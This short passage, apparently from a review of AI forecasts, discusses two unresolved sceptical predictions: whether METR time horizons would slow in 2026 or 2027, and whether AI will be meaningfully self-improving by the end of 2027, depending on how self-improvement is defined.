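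Other sceptical forecasts are still unresolved. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but by mid-2026 METR's older tasks had become too easy to test this. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's findings already contradict this if AI-assisted research counts as self-improvement, but the prediction still holds if AI has to develop its successor without people. Both sides would need to agree on a definition before the end of 2027 for the outcome to resolve their disagreement.
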